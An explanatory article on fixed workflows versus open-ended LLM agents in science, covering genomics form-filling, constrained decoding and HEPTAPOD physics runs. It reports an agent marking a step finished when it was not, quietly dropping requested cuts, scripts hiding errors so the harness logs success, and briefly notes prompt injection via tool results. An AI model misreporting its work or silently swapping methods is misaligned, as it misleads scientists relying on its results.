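# Fixed Workflows and Open-Ended Agents in AI-Assisted Science

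## What is the difference between a fixed workflow and an open-ended agent?

Fixed workflows and open-ended agents both connect a language model to scientific software, but they differ in who works out the procedure and when. In a fixed workflow, people write the steps, branches and checks before the run begins. The model fills slots, which are places where it supplies a value, a label, or a piece of text or code, and it cannot add or reorder steps. In an open-ended agent, the model works out the procedure during the run. It receives a goal and access to some software, chooses its next action after each result, and decides when to stop. The same model and statistical package can be used in either design.

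### Models, tools and workflow engines

A language model is a program that takes text as input and outputs a likely continuation, which it learns to do by training on very large amounts of text. It usually picks each fragment by a weighted random draw, so the same request can give different outputs. On its own, it can only produce text, so it cannot open a data file or fit a curve. It can do such things by using tools, which are programs, databases or instruments that it can call through a defined interface. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured request that names the tool and gives its inputs. Ordinary code around the model, which developers call the harness, then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input.

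Each request has to match a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields it must have and the values they may take. A tool for human genetic data might require a field for the chromosome and accept only 1 to 22, X and Y. *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026) defines a "typed tool" as one that rejects any request that violates its schema before anything runs, and that carries out the same deterministic procedure for every valid request, whichever model issued it. A tool that runs any Python script the model hands it also has a schema (one field, containing a script), but it isn't a typed tool because the procedure changes with every script.

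Scientists were chaining programs together long before language models. In *A Terminology for Scientific Workflow Systems*, Suter, Coleman and colleagues (2025) trace the term "scientific workflow" to 1996 and report that hundreds of systems now manage such chains. Many of these systems represent the work as a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Each node is a task, and each arrow runs from one task to another that depends on it. No path of arrows leads back to its start, so the tasks can always be ordered so that each one runs after those it depends on. A workflow engine such as Galaxy, Nextflow or Snakemake runs the graph, starting each task once its inputs exist, running independent tasks in parallel, retrying tasks that fail and logging what it did. That log is the core of a result's provenance, the record of which inputs, software versions, parameters and steps produced the result.

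### Anthropic's distinction

Much of the vocabulary for the newer systems comes from *Building effective agents*, a post that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2024. It separates workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", so a reader cannot tell from the label "agentic" which of the two a piece of scientific software is. The word "agent" is often unclear too. Willison, in a short blog commentary also titled *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who use the word assume that everyone shares their unstated definition.

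Anthropic recommended workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for open-ended problems where developers can't predict the number of steps or plan the path in advance. It also advised developers to try the simplest arrangement first, which might involve neither.

The difference is a matter of degree, and some of Anthropic's own examples fall in between. In one of its five workflow patterns, people write the code path, but a central model decides during the run how to break the task into subtasks, which it hands to other models. Agents can also have limits fixed in advance. Anthropic notes that developers commonly give them stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of turns.

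Older scientific workflows were not all rigid. Suter and colleagues describe engines that activate or skip a branch when a measured value crosses a threshold, and others that hand control to the user or to "an automated external decision process" during a run. A language model could serve as that external process. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) proposes a continuum with four levels. At the first, a learned model computes a result but does not change the sequence of tasks. At the second, its output selects among a bounded set of next steps. At the third, it repeatedly creates, cancels or reprioritises tasks, and at the fourth, the workflow's results also update the model. The levels cover every kind of learned model, including non-language models that steer molecular simulations. Alnasir treats human supervision separately, so a person may approve every decision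 at the fourth level or none at the first.

### One question, two designs

Suppose a geneticist wants to compare genetic variants, the places where people's DNA differs, in European and African populations across chromosomes 1 to 5. Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026) pose this question in *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*. They built a system around the 1000 Genomes data, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. They regard running a workflow as largely solved, but say scientists still specify workflows mostly by hand.

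The geneticist, working by hand, looks up the catalogue's population codes, such as EUR for European and AFR for African. She locates the right variant file for each chromosome, decides how many parallel jobs suit her computer cluster, and prepares the configuration files that a script uses to generate the DAG. If she cares about one gene rather than a whole chromosome, she also looks up its coordinates in the correct edition of the reference genome and extracts only that region. The number of jobs she needs then depends on how much data she extracts. Balis and colleagues found 166,052 rows of data for a large immune region on chromosome 6 and 136 rows for the gene behind sickle cell disease. One job was enough for the sickle cell gene, while a default plan would have launched 66 in parallel. They estimate that an expert needs 30 to 50 minutes for a query about three genes in five populations,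 and that the knowledge involved would typically take two experts. These are the developers' own estimates, and they did not time anyone doing the task.

A fixed workflow and an open-ended agent assign her decisions differently:

| Decision | Fixed workflow | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data files | People, through a table that links population codes to files | The model, by searching the catalogue |
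| Software | People, who name the programs and versions | The model, from the tools on offer or by writing a script |
| Parameters | People set the defaults and limits; the model may fill slots such as population and chromosome | The model |
| Order of steps | People, in the DAG | The model, one call at a time |
| Stopping point | People: the run ends with the last task in the DAG | The model, within any cap in the harness |

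In the fixed workflow, the model turns her sentence into a short form listing the populations EUR and AFR and chromosomes 1 to 5. Prewritten code builds the DAG from the form, so execution authority, the power to determine exactly what runs, stays with that code. The form can still be wrong. If she asks about the Yoruba of Nigeria, who have their own population code, and the model enters AFR, the form matches the schema, the engine completes every task, and she receives an answer to a question she did not ask. This is a silent error, a wrong result from a run that reports no fault. A validator, which checks an intermediate or final result, can catch some of these errors, for instance by comparing the number of people in the analysis with the number she expects.

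The agent gets the same sentence but no form. It might list the files in the catalogue, read the table of samples and write a script that counts variants in each group. The catalogue has more people from one group than the other, and a larger sample turns up more rare variants. If the agent has read the sample table, it may draw equal numbers from each group, as a careful geneticist would. On another run it may skip this step. The fixed workflow either always equalises the samples or never does, depending on whether its code includes the step.

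### The transition rule

Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, express both designs in one formalism, the finite state machine:

M = (S, Σ, δ, s0, F)

- S is the set of stages that a run can be in. For the geneticist these might be fetching, extracting, counting, comparing and finished.
- Σ is the set of events and data that can arrive, such as "download complete" or "task failed".
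- δ is the transition rule, δ: S × Σ → S. Given the current stage and an event, it returns the next stage.
- s0 is the stage in which the run starts, here fetching.
- F is the subset of S in which the run may end, here finished.

Running the workflow means applying δ over and over. From fetching, "download complete" leads to extracting; from extracting, "rows ready" leads to counting; and so on until the run reaches a stage in F. In a fixed workflow people write δ in advance, and two runs that receive the same events pass through the same stages. (The numbers will also agree only if the program inside each stage is deterministic.)

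Shin and colleagues map each node of a DAG to one state, which works for a single chain of steps. If five chromosomes go through extraction at the same time, the state also has to record which of them have finished, and there are 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. The transition rule is still fixed, but nobody has to write out 32 entries because the engine derives them from the arrows of the graph.

In an agent, the model supplies δ during the run. After each event, the harness passes the history to the model, and the model outputs the next call. δ has no value for that situation until the model does this. This requires two changes to the formalism. First, the choice depends on everything in the model's input, so the state becomes the whole transcript, and S no longer has a short list of members. Second, the model usually draws its output at random, so δ returns a probability distribution over next steps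 instead of a single step.

Shin and colleagues describe five levels of machine. A static machine has the δ above. An adaptive machine also takes observations O from the running system, δ: S × Σ × O → S, which covers ordinary conditional branches. A learning machine updates its rule from its history, and an optimising machine searches for the rule that minimises a cost function. The fifth level is M′ = Ω(M, C, G), in which an operator Ω takes the current machine M, the context C and the goals G and returns a new machine, possibly with different stages and goals. An agent with a settled goal and a closed list of tools needs much less than Ω. The level matters to anyone who has to check a system before using it. Shin and colleagues call verification tractable for a static δ and undecidable for Ω, meaning that no general procedure could determine in advance whether such a machine will behave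 correctly. They don't prove either claim, though the first is easy to accept because a person can read a finite rule.

### Between the extremes

Four intermediate designs recur in scientific software, and they differ in which parts of the machine the model supplies:

- **A model that fills parameters.** In the system of Balis and colleagues the model outputs only a structured request (populations, chromosomes, regions) and ordinary code builds the DAG, so people have written δ and the model contributes one of its inputs.
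- **A model that writes a workflow for review.** Here the model drafts the steps and their order, as in *From Prompt to Pipeline* (2025), a study of language models that generate Galaxy and Nextflow workflows, and a person can read and correct the draft before an engine runs it.
- **An agent limited to typed tools.** The model chooses each call during the run, but only from procedures that people have written and tested, an approach close to that of *HEPTAPOD* (2025), a framework for high-energy physics that checks every call against a schema before execution.
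- **An agent that writes and runs its own code.** The model can add stages that nobody listed, as with Coscientist, a chemistry agent whose four commands, as Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scientific Intelligence*, recount, include one for Python.

The order of the middle two is debatable, because which one counts as more open depends on whether one worries about unfamiliar steps or unseen sequences. A model that writes a workflow for review can invent any step, but the geneticist can see the whole plan before it touches her data. An agent limited to typed tools cannot invent steps, but nobody sees the sequence until it has run.

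Commercial products have begun to mix these designs. In late May 2026 Anthropic released "dynamic workflows" in Claude Code, its programming agent. *A harness for every task* (2026), which Anthropic posted the following week, explains that the model writes a script to start and coordinate many other agents, and separate software runs the script. The script contains the loops and branches that the model would decide turn by turn in an ordinary agent session, a difference that Anthropic's documentation describes as "who holds the plan." Each agent that the script starts still chooses its own tool calls within its step. The software blocks the script from reading the clock or generating random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls. Users can read the script before they approve it, although some permission settings let it start without asking them. About a year and a half earlier,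 Anthropic had used "workflow" for code paths written in advance, but the word now also covers a path that a model writes minutes before the run.

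## How does a language model work inside a fixed workflow?

In a fixed workflow, the model usually turns a request into a short form that developers call a structured intent. The form's slots can hold values, labels or longer content. In program-search loops, for example, the model writes a whole function, which fixed code then runs and scores.

### One query, from sentence to DAG

In the 1000 Genomes system of Balis and colleagues, the geneticist might ask for a comparison of European and African populations in the HLA region, the large immune region on chromosome 6. A component called the Conductor handles the conversation, sorts the request by field, and passes it to the Workflow Composer, which sends it to a language model together with expert-written documents.

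Balis and colleagues call these documents Skills, and there are five of them. One maps population names to the catalogue's codes, and another maps genes and regions to coordinates, which are positions counted along a chromosome. A third links research topics to regions and types of analysis. The other two cover where the data files are and how to fill in the form. With their help, the model fills the slots like this:

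| Words in the request | Value in the form | Document that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| European | EUR | Populations |
| African | AFR | Populations |
| HLA region | Chromosome 6, positions 28,477,797 to 33,448,354 | Genomic regions |
| Compare | Population comparison | Research contexts |

The harness then checks the form against its schema, which can require that the population is one of the known codes and that a start position is a whole number. If the form fails, the harness can reject it or return the error to the model for another attempt. Typed tools for laboratory instruments apply the same check before any hardware moves. A request can also be too vague for the model to fill in the form. For example, the test query "Check TP53 for mutations" names a gene but no population. When a request is ambiguous, the Conductor asks the scientist to clarify it.

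The geneticist next sees a description of the plan, which she can approve, correct or reject. Once she approves, a third component downloads the data to a computer cluster and measures how much data arrived and how many processors are available. Ordinary code generates the DAG only after these measurements. For the HLA region, the provisional plan had 100 parallel jobs, but the final DAG had 51 after the system counted the rows. The geneticist sees the number of tasks and the expected storage and running time, then approves a second time, and the engine runs the graph.

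Balis and colleagues claim that identical intents always produce identical workflows, but the row count and the number of processors must also match, because the generator reads those too. A fixed rule also isn't necessarily a good one. For example, the generator assigned one job to the gene BRCA1, with 2,369 rows, and ten to BRCA2, with 2,502.

### Constrained decoding

Developers can make sure a form matches its schema by checking it after the model fills it in, or by using constrained decoding, which prevents the model from producing anything that doesn't match. Balis and colleagues require the output to fit a schema but do not say which method they use.

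Constrained decoding limits which token, or fragment of text, the model can pick next by removing every token that would break the schema. Suppose the chromosome field accepts only 1 to 22, X and Y, and the model has produced a 2. If each token is one character, the filter allows 0, 1, 2 or the end of the field. It blocks 7 because 27 is not an accepted value.

*ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraining model output, gives a general definition. Let Φ be a test that a finished text either passes or fails, and let ω be the text so far. Then ω is completable if some continuation ω′ exists such that the whole text passes:

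completable(ω, Φ) = ∃ω′ : Φ(ωω′)

Constrained decoding ensures at every step that the partial text can still be completed into one that passes the check Φ. The method is sound if every text it returns passes Φ, and complete if it can return every text that passes. Because both properties concern only Φ, a sound and complete method can still return the wrong text. For example, if Φ tests only whether a population code exists, EUR and AFR both pass, whichever one the geneticist meant.

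Φ is usually a JSON Schema, a standard way of describing structured data. According to *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), commercial providers such as OpenAI have built support for it into their interfaces. Some libraries, such as Outlines, compile the schema into a finite state machine. A fixed workflow is also a finite state machine, but here the states are positions in the form and the events are tokens.

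In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested the filter on five models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model did 14 tasks, such as extracting prices from a receipt. Without the filter, four of the models produced output that matched the schema on 11 to 13 of the tasks, and the fifth did so on all 14. With the filter, all five matched it on every task.

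The filter also improved some of the content. On the receipt, two models had written prices as text, sometimes with a dollar sign, where the schema required numbers. The filter forced them to produce numbers, and the numbers were right. It did not help when a model had missed part of the request. One task called for a web search and then an email. The smallest model produced only the search, and the filter did not change that because the schema required only one action. Another model produced both, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." That output got full marks because Chavan's scoring checked only that the email had a body. Chavan is the preprint's only author and designed its small set of tasks himself, so the exact rates matter less than the kinds of failure.

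The filter may also make answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a small model may need to write out partial results before it answers, and that a rigid form leaves no suitable place for them. The model then fills in the form correctly but with a wrong answer ("wrong answer, valid schema"). The filter raised or preserved accuracy in almost all of Chavan's tests, but his tasks mostly involved copying and formatting, where partial results matter little. Filling in a geneticist's form is closer to these tasks, unless it requires reasoning, such as working out which genes a disease involves.

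Constrained decoding creates a problem when a request names a population that the catalogue lacks. An unconstrained model might output an invalid code, which the check would catch. With constrained decoding, the model can only choose from the schema's list of known populations, so it returns a valid code for the wrong people. A schema avoids this if its list includes an entry such as "not in the catalogue", which the harness can turn into a question for the scientist.

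### The test on 150 queries

Balis and colleagues tested how often models fill the form correctly. They used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to generate 150 queries with correct answers, 30 in each of five tiers, and a genomics specialist verified them. A form counted as correct only if every field matched, including the exact start and end of each region. The table gives the percentage of correct forms when the models had all five documents, followed by the overall scores with and without the documents.

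| Tier | Example | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact codes | EUR and AFR on chromosome 21 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Common names | Rare variants in British people | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Implied meaning | Variation in drug response among South Asians | 86.7 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Missing details | Mutations in TP53 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 13.3 |
| Invalid terms | Rare variants in the "HBP" gene | 56.7 | 60.0 | 26.7 |
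| All queries, with documents | | 83.3 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
| All queries, no documents | | 44.0 | 39.3 | 27.4 |

Most of the gain came from two documents, a table of population codes and a table of coordinates. Opus 4.6 scored 80.0% with only these two, compared with 57.3% with only the documents on data sources and research topics. More documents did not always help. GPT-4.1-mini, the weakest of the three models, scored 70.7% with the two tables and 62.0% with all five documents.

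The rise from 44% to 83% is partly due to scoring. Without the documents, the models got between 0% and 10% of the implied-meaning queries right. They may well have been able to link breast cancer susceptibility to BRCA1 and BRCA2, but a correct form also needed exact coordinates, and where a region starts and ends is partly a convention. Models given the documents could copy the coordinates from them. This is a real benefit because the workflow needs the coordinates, but the documents helped mostly as a lookup table.

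The weak tiers better indicate how such a system would behave with real users, who leave things out and misspell names. With the documents, Opus 4.6 filled 25 of the 150 forms incorrectly, and 13 of those were for queries with invalid terms. One of these queries asks about a gene called HBP, one letter away from HBB, the sickle cell gene. The useful response is probably to ask what the scientist meant. The published scores are for completed forms, and Balis and colleagues do not report how often the Conductor's questions or the scientist's review would have caught a wrong one. One query changes a tier's score by 3.3 points, so GPT-5.4's lead over Opus 4.6 in each of the last two tiers is a single query.

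One of the documents also reduced how much data the system downloaded, because it explains how to extract a region from a file without fetching the whole chromosome. Across six regions, the system downloaded 1.69 GB, 92% less than the 21.6 GB needed to fetch whole chromosomes. But an expert wouldn't fetch a whole chromosome for a question about one gene, and the manual procedure that Balis and colleagues describe elsewhere in the paper uses the same extraction. Extraction doesn't reduce the download when a query covers a whole chromosome.

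The documents can be wrong too. The document on data sources gives an estimate of 50 MB for the HLA region, but the system measured 1.57 GB. The estimate might refer to compressed files, but Balis and colleagues do not explain the gap. A mistake in a population code or a coordinate would be more serious, because it would affect every query that used it. But it would be easier to fix than a mistake in a model, since an expert can correct the line in the table.

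### When the value is wrong

Suppose the geneticist asks about the sickle cell gene, and the model fills in the coordinates from GRCh38, a newer edition of the reference genome, while the data files use GRCh37. The gene's position differs between the two editions by many times its own length. Like the mix-up over the Yoruba, this error is silent. The form matches the schema and the run finishes, but the comparison she receives, though computed correctly, covers the wrong piece of chromosome 11.

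If the model filled in a form wrongly but the tasks still ran, the engine's log would look the same as for a correct run. Balis and colleagues ran three queries from start to finish, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash filling in the forms. All the fields were correct and none of the 220 tasks failed. Only the correct fields show that the system answered the right questions, and the researchers could check them only because they already knew what the forms should contain.

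The geneticist's review of the plan is the main defence, and it works better for some slots than for others. She would probably notice AFR where she had asked about the Yoruba, but few people would spot a wrong eight-digit coordinate. Ordinary code can check the coordinates by looking up which genes lie between them and comparing those genes with the one in her request. Better still, the model could output only the gene's name, and code could fetch the coordinates from the table. That would prevent copying mistakes, though the model could still choose the wrong gene.

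### Asking for the whole workflow

Developers could ask the model to write the workflow itself instead of building a generator for each kind of question. Early results were poor. *Large Language Models to the Rescue* (2023) tested GPT-3.5. According to Yildiz and Peterka, the model explained existing workflows well but struggled to modify or extend them.

In *From Prompt to Pipeline*, Alam and Roy tested three later models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on ten bioinformatics workflows. Five were for Galaxy, which has a graphical interface, and five for Nextflow, which uses scripts. They started with a plain instruction and used more detailed prompts if the result was incomplete or wrong. In the Galaxy tests, the models gave instructions and the researchers built the workflows by hand. Some of the instructions were right the first time. When asked which coding exon (a protein-coding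 stretch of a gene) on chromosome 22 has the most single-letter variants, all three models gave steps that led to the same exon as the official tutorial. Balis and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the Galaxy workflows were structurally plausible but that none ran without manual correction. Every Galaxy workflow did need a person to build it, but the results Alam and Roy describe were more mixed than this summary.

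There were two kinds of failure. In the first, the model recommended unavailable programs. GPT-4o did this for a workflow that annotates a bacterial genome, naming programs that Alam and Roy could not find in Galaxy. Two more detailed prompts led to other unavailable programs, and Alam and Roy could not build the workflow as described. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a usable version on its first attempt. Recommending an unavailable program is an easy error to notice because the person can't find the program.

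The other kind is harder to see. One task was to match regions of the mouse genome to genes. The data file labelled chromosomes with plain numbers, including 20 for X and 21 for Y, while the gene file used labels such as chr1 and chrX. GPT-4o planned the steps in a sensible order but left out converting the labels, so the matching step could not pair the regions with their genes correctly. A second prompt solved the problem, but someone had to find the mismatch first, because the prompt described it and told the model to fix it.

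Yildiz and Peterka (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Speak Scientific Workflows?*, looked at less common software, including three systems that connect simulations to analysis programs on supercomputers. A version presented in November 2025 covers o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3. The researchers asked each model for a configuration file, which lists the tasks and the data passed between them. They compared it with a correct file using BLEU, which scores the overlap in short word sequences from 0 to 100.

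Average scores ranged from 34 to 45. The models did best on ADIOS2, and Yildiz and Peterka attribute this to its more extensive online documentation. For Wilkins, a less widely used system, o3 wrote "inputs" and "outputs" where the software requires "inports" and "outports", and added fields that do not exist. One OpenAI model cited a made-up documentation page, with a link to someone's personal blog.

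Yildiz and Peterka then added an example configuration file for a simple two-task workflow to the request. Average BLEU scores rose to between 84 and 92, and o3 produced a correct Wilkins file. BLEU measures resemblance to a correct file, so a file can score highly and still fail because of one wrong field name. An example in the same format will also raise the score whether or not the model has understood the system. But o3's correct file suggests that the model mainly did not know the conventions of Wilkins.

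*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025), a study of office automation, also found obvious structural errors in 17.3% of 108 workflows written by GPT-4o and 12% of those written by Llama 3.3. Software can detect such errors and sometimes repair them, but it would not detect that a step for converting chromosome labels was missing.

The most recent models in these studies date from mid-2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Neither the Galaxy tests nor the configuration tests let a model run its own workflow, read the error message and try again. Doing so would probably have exposed the invented field names. The closest evidence from 2026 is the form-filling test of Balis and colleagues, an easier task than writing a workflow. Opus 4.6 still filled in fewer than half of the forms correctly without any of the expert-written documents.

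## How does an open-ended agent choose and call its tools?

An open-ended agent receives the result of each step before it chooses the next, unlike the models in the Galaxy and configuration tests. Developers call this cycle the agent loop.

### The agent loop

Each pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text that the model receives as input. It holds standing instructions, the user's request, a description of every tool, and a record of the run so far.
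2. The model outputs either a tool call or a final answer.
3. The harness checks a call against the tool's schema. If the call fails the check, the harness returns an error message and runs nothing.
4. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context.
5. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit in the harness, such as a maximum number of calls.

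*From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025), a survey of scientific agents, uses the term "policy" for the rule by which an agent picks its next action. Unlike the δ of a fixed workflow, the policy results from the model's training and the wording of the context. A plan the model writes for itself is just more text in the context, and an ordinary harness doesn't make the model follow it.

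The descriptions in step 1 strongly influence which tool the model picks. In *HEPTAPOD*, the physics framework, each tool comes with a schema and a short explanation of what it is for and what its outputs mean. The harness sends both with every request. The model uses the schema to decide how to call the tool and the explanation to decide whether to call it, so a few sentences of English can determine which method the agent uses. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), another survey, most agent systems never check whether the chosen tool suited the task, and the final report looks the same either way.

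Tool results go into the same context as the instructions, which makes prompt injection possible.

### Picking a tool or writing code

An agent can act by choosing from a list of tools or by writing new code. Two chemistry agents from 2023, both built on GPT-4, are early examples.

*Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes ChemCrow, an agent that chose from 18 tools, including a literature search, a reaction planner and a connection to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic synthesis platform. On each pass, the model wrote a thought, the name of a tool and an input for it. Text generation then paused while ordinary code ran the tool and returned an "observation". When a user asked for an insect repellent, ChemCrow found the compound DEET, planned a synthesis and sent it to the robot. If RoboRXN rejected a procedure it could not run, for example because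 there was not enough solvent, ChemCrow read the rejection and changed the procedure until the platform accepted it. A hard-coded rule, rather than the model, stopped the run if a requested molecule was a known controlled chemical.

Coscientist could also write programs. Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, gave it commands to search the web, read documentation, run Python and carry out experiments. The Python command ran the model's scripts in an isolated container to protect the rest of the computer. One task required a heater–shaker released after the model's training data ended. The first script called a method that did not exist. The model searched the documentation and corrected the script, and the robot ran it. Chemical analysis found the expected products of the task's two reactions, although the researchers still moved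 the plates by hand.

HEPTAPOD's agent can call predefined tools or write its own code. Its developers reserve tools for operations that recur across analyses, have stable inputs and outputs, depend on outside software, or must give identical results every time. They also want a reader to be able to judge a tool call without reading any code. They leave one-off jobs, such as an unusual plot, to code that the model writes, and note that someone has to check this code again on every run.

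Code that the model writes can also hide failures from the harness. HEPTAPOD's tools report an error when, for example, an outside program exits with a failure status. But a script can catch its own error, substitute a default value and exit normally, and the harness then records a success.

Many agents have followed these two. Wei and colleagues list Robin, which proposed a new therapeutic use for an existing drug, and the Virtual Lab, which designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments). Kosmos runs for hours, reads thousands of papers and executes tens of thousands of lines of analysis code per task, according to *Speak to a Protein*. Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, is a separate system from Coscientist despite the similar name. Some developers have kept the model's role narrower. In the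 DNA sequencing system that Bandara, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *BaseCamp*, agents select and configure established programs and interpret their output, but the programs do all the sequence analysis. According to *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey from May, current systems are strong at searching, drafting and coding but much weaker at validating results, rejecting bad directions and handling exceptions.

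### One physics task in HEPTAPOD

A leptoquark is a hypothetical particle that would decay into a lepton, such as an electron, and a quark. The quark would appear in a detector as a jet, a narrow spray of particles. HEPTAPOD's developers asked an agent to simulate pairs of leptoquarks at three masses (1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 GeV), reconstruct the mass from the leptons and jets, and plot it. If the simulation works, each plot peaks at the mass set in the simulation.

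The model was GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download. It started with two run cards, which are settings files for physics programs, and a file defining the leptoquark. The user asked for 10,000 events, "reasonable" lepton–jet separation and experimental cuts, and a to-do list before any work began.

The model listed the files and wrote a to-do list. It called FeynRules to convert the particle definition, then MadGraph to generate collisions. MadGraph's result included the mass and file location for each of the three runs, so the model did not have to work these out from folder names. It then called Pythia once for each mass to simulate the particles that come out of the collisions.

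The next step was jet clustering, which groups the simulated particles into jets. The published transcript, which the developers simplified, shows clustering calls for only the first two masses, but the model marked the step as finished for all three in its to-do list. Some calls later, a tool's output showed that the jet file for the third mass did not exist. The model ran the missing clustering, repeated the steps that depended on it and completed the reconstruction. It wrote its own Python script for the plot, which showed peaks at the right masses.

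The table lists the decisions that remained open until the run.

| Decision | What the model did | What the harness enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Called physics tools for the simulation and analysis, and wrote Python for the plot | The model could call only the tools it had been given, though these included a command line and Python |
| Arguments | Set the jet radius and the minimum lepton–jet separation to 0.4 | Each value had to have the right type, and file paths had to stay inside the workspace |
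| Order | Wrote the to-do list and later revised it | No set order, but a tool returned an error if its input file was missing |
| Retries | Repeated the failed reconstruction | Tool failures came back as short messages in a standard format |
| Changes after a failure | Added the missing clustering step | No check on whether the change suited the analysis |
| Good enough | Declared the task finished after making the plot | No check on the physics |

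The developers, not the harness, checked whether the peaks were in the right place. They repeated the task ten times and counted a run as successful only if the peaks fell within 10% of the three masses. Seven runs succeeded. When the agent had only a command line, file access and Python, no run succeeded, partly because the model had to pass whole scripts as arguments and often produced malformed calls.

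### How errors compound

HEPTAPOD runs with physics tools, both successful and unsuccessful, averaged 38 calls, so even a small chance of error at each call adds up.

Suppose a task takes N = 30 steps, each step has an error rate of ε = 0.02, and any error ruins the result. The chance of success is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. Now suppose the agent detects and repairs a share r of its errors. A step then leaves a lasting error with probability ε(1 − r), so the chance of success is:

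P = (1 − ε(1 − r))^N

If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, the lasting error rate falls to 0.4% per step, and 0.996³⁰ is about 89%.

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 30 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 13% |
| 50% | 74% | 37% |
| 80% | 89% | 67% |

This calculation applies to steps where a model makes a choice. If a fixed workflow has 30 steps and the model fills in one form, the calculation applies to only that step. The other 29 run code that people can test in advance.

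The formula assumes that an error at one step does not affect the chance of an error at the next, and that every error is equally easy to repair. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls this "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law."

The assumption fails in real runs because later steps build on earlier ones. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of the gap may be due to some tasks being hard throughout, which would make errors cluster even if one does not cause the next.

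Clustered errors leave more runs error-free than independent errors at the same rate. If each step depended only on the one before, the software figures would imply that about 4.8% of steps are wrong. If those errors were independent, 23% of 30-step runs would have none. With clustering, 40% have none, but the remaining runs contain more errors each. This fits the pattern in *The Horizon Gap*, where runs tend either to go well or to fail badly. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent, and attributes this to correlated errors. Correlation alone is an unlikely explanation, because it increases the share of error-free runs at a given error rate. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps.

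*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic model in which a run can be clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q, and a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails for good with probability b. Here r is the chance of recovery per step, not the share of errors repaired. In an illustrative case with q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, raising r from 0 to 0.25 increases the chance of surviving 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%. At r = 0.25, a contaminated run recovers before it fails about 83% of the time (0.25 / 0.30), close to the 80% in the simpler calculation.

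### Recovery

Recovery from errors is the agent's main technical advantage over a fixed workflow. A workflow engine can retry a failed task or follow a branch that someone wrote for that failure, but it cannot read an unfamiliar error message, look up the documentation and rewrite the call, as Coscientist did with the heater–shaker. The HEPTAPOD repair is a weaker example. Its developers point out that the missing file would typically have stopped a conventional script, but a fixed workflow would have clustered the jets for all three masses, so the agent was repairing an error made possible by its freedom to choose its own steps.

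How often agents recover from a mistake depends on the feedback they get. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, agents solved the task after a first mistake 72% of the time in software engineering and 19% in computer use. Software agents usually overlooked the mistake in their own reasoning, but a failing test or an error message exposed it. If 55% of runs have no errors and the rest recover at these rates, about 87% succeed at the software rate and 63% at the computer-use rate. The bioinformatics agents tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unfixed.

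Agents have more trouble with errors that produce no error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that planted faults in tools, where agents flagged an explicit error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in 59%. *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, similarly found that most agents eventually got past explicit errors but struggled with long sequences of steps when no error prompted them. Even explicit errors could take a long time to get past. One model received 468 rejections for invalid building sites before seven of its placements succeeded.

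### Replacing the method

An error message shows that a step failed, but usually not which alternatives are scientifically valid. The agent can try anything its tools allow, and the harness accepts whatever runs. Suppose the geneticist's agent cannot download the GRCh37 file for chromosome 6. It could try again, ask her what to do, or download the GRCh38 version instead. Downloading GRCh38 would clear the error, and the harness would record a successful recovery. But unless the agent also converted the coordinates, it would mix up the two editions, as in the sickle cell example.

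The HEPTAPOD transcript contains a milder change of method. The first to-do list included minimum momenta and an angular limit for leptons and jets, the kind of experimental cuts the user had requested. The revised list and the model's closing summary both left these out. The model also planned to take the smallest mass among all lepton–jet pairings, whereas the developers choose the pairing whose two reconstructed masses are closest, then take the smaller mass. This difference probably didn't affect the plot, because the agent passed the calculation to a tool with a template for symmetric decays. If the agent had written that step itself, it might well have computed the wrong quantity.

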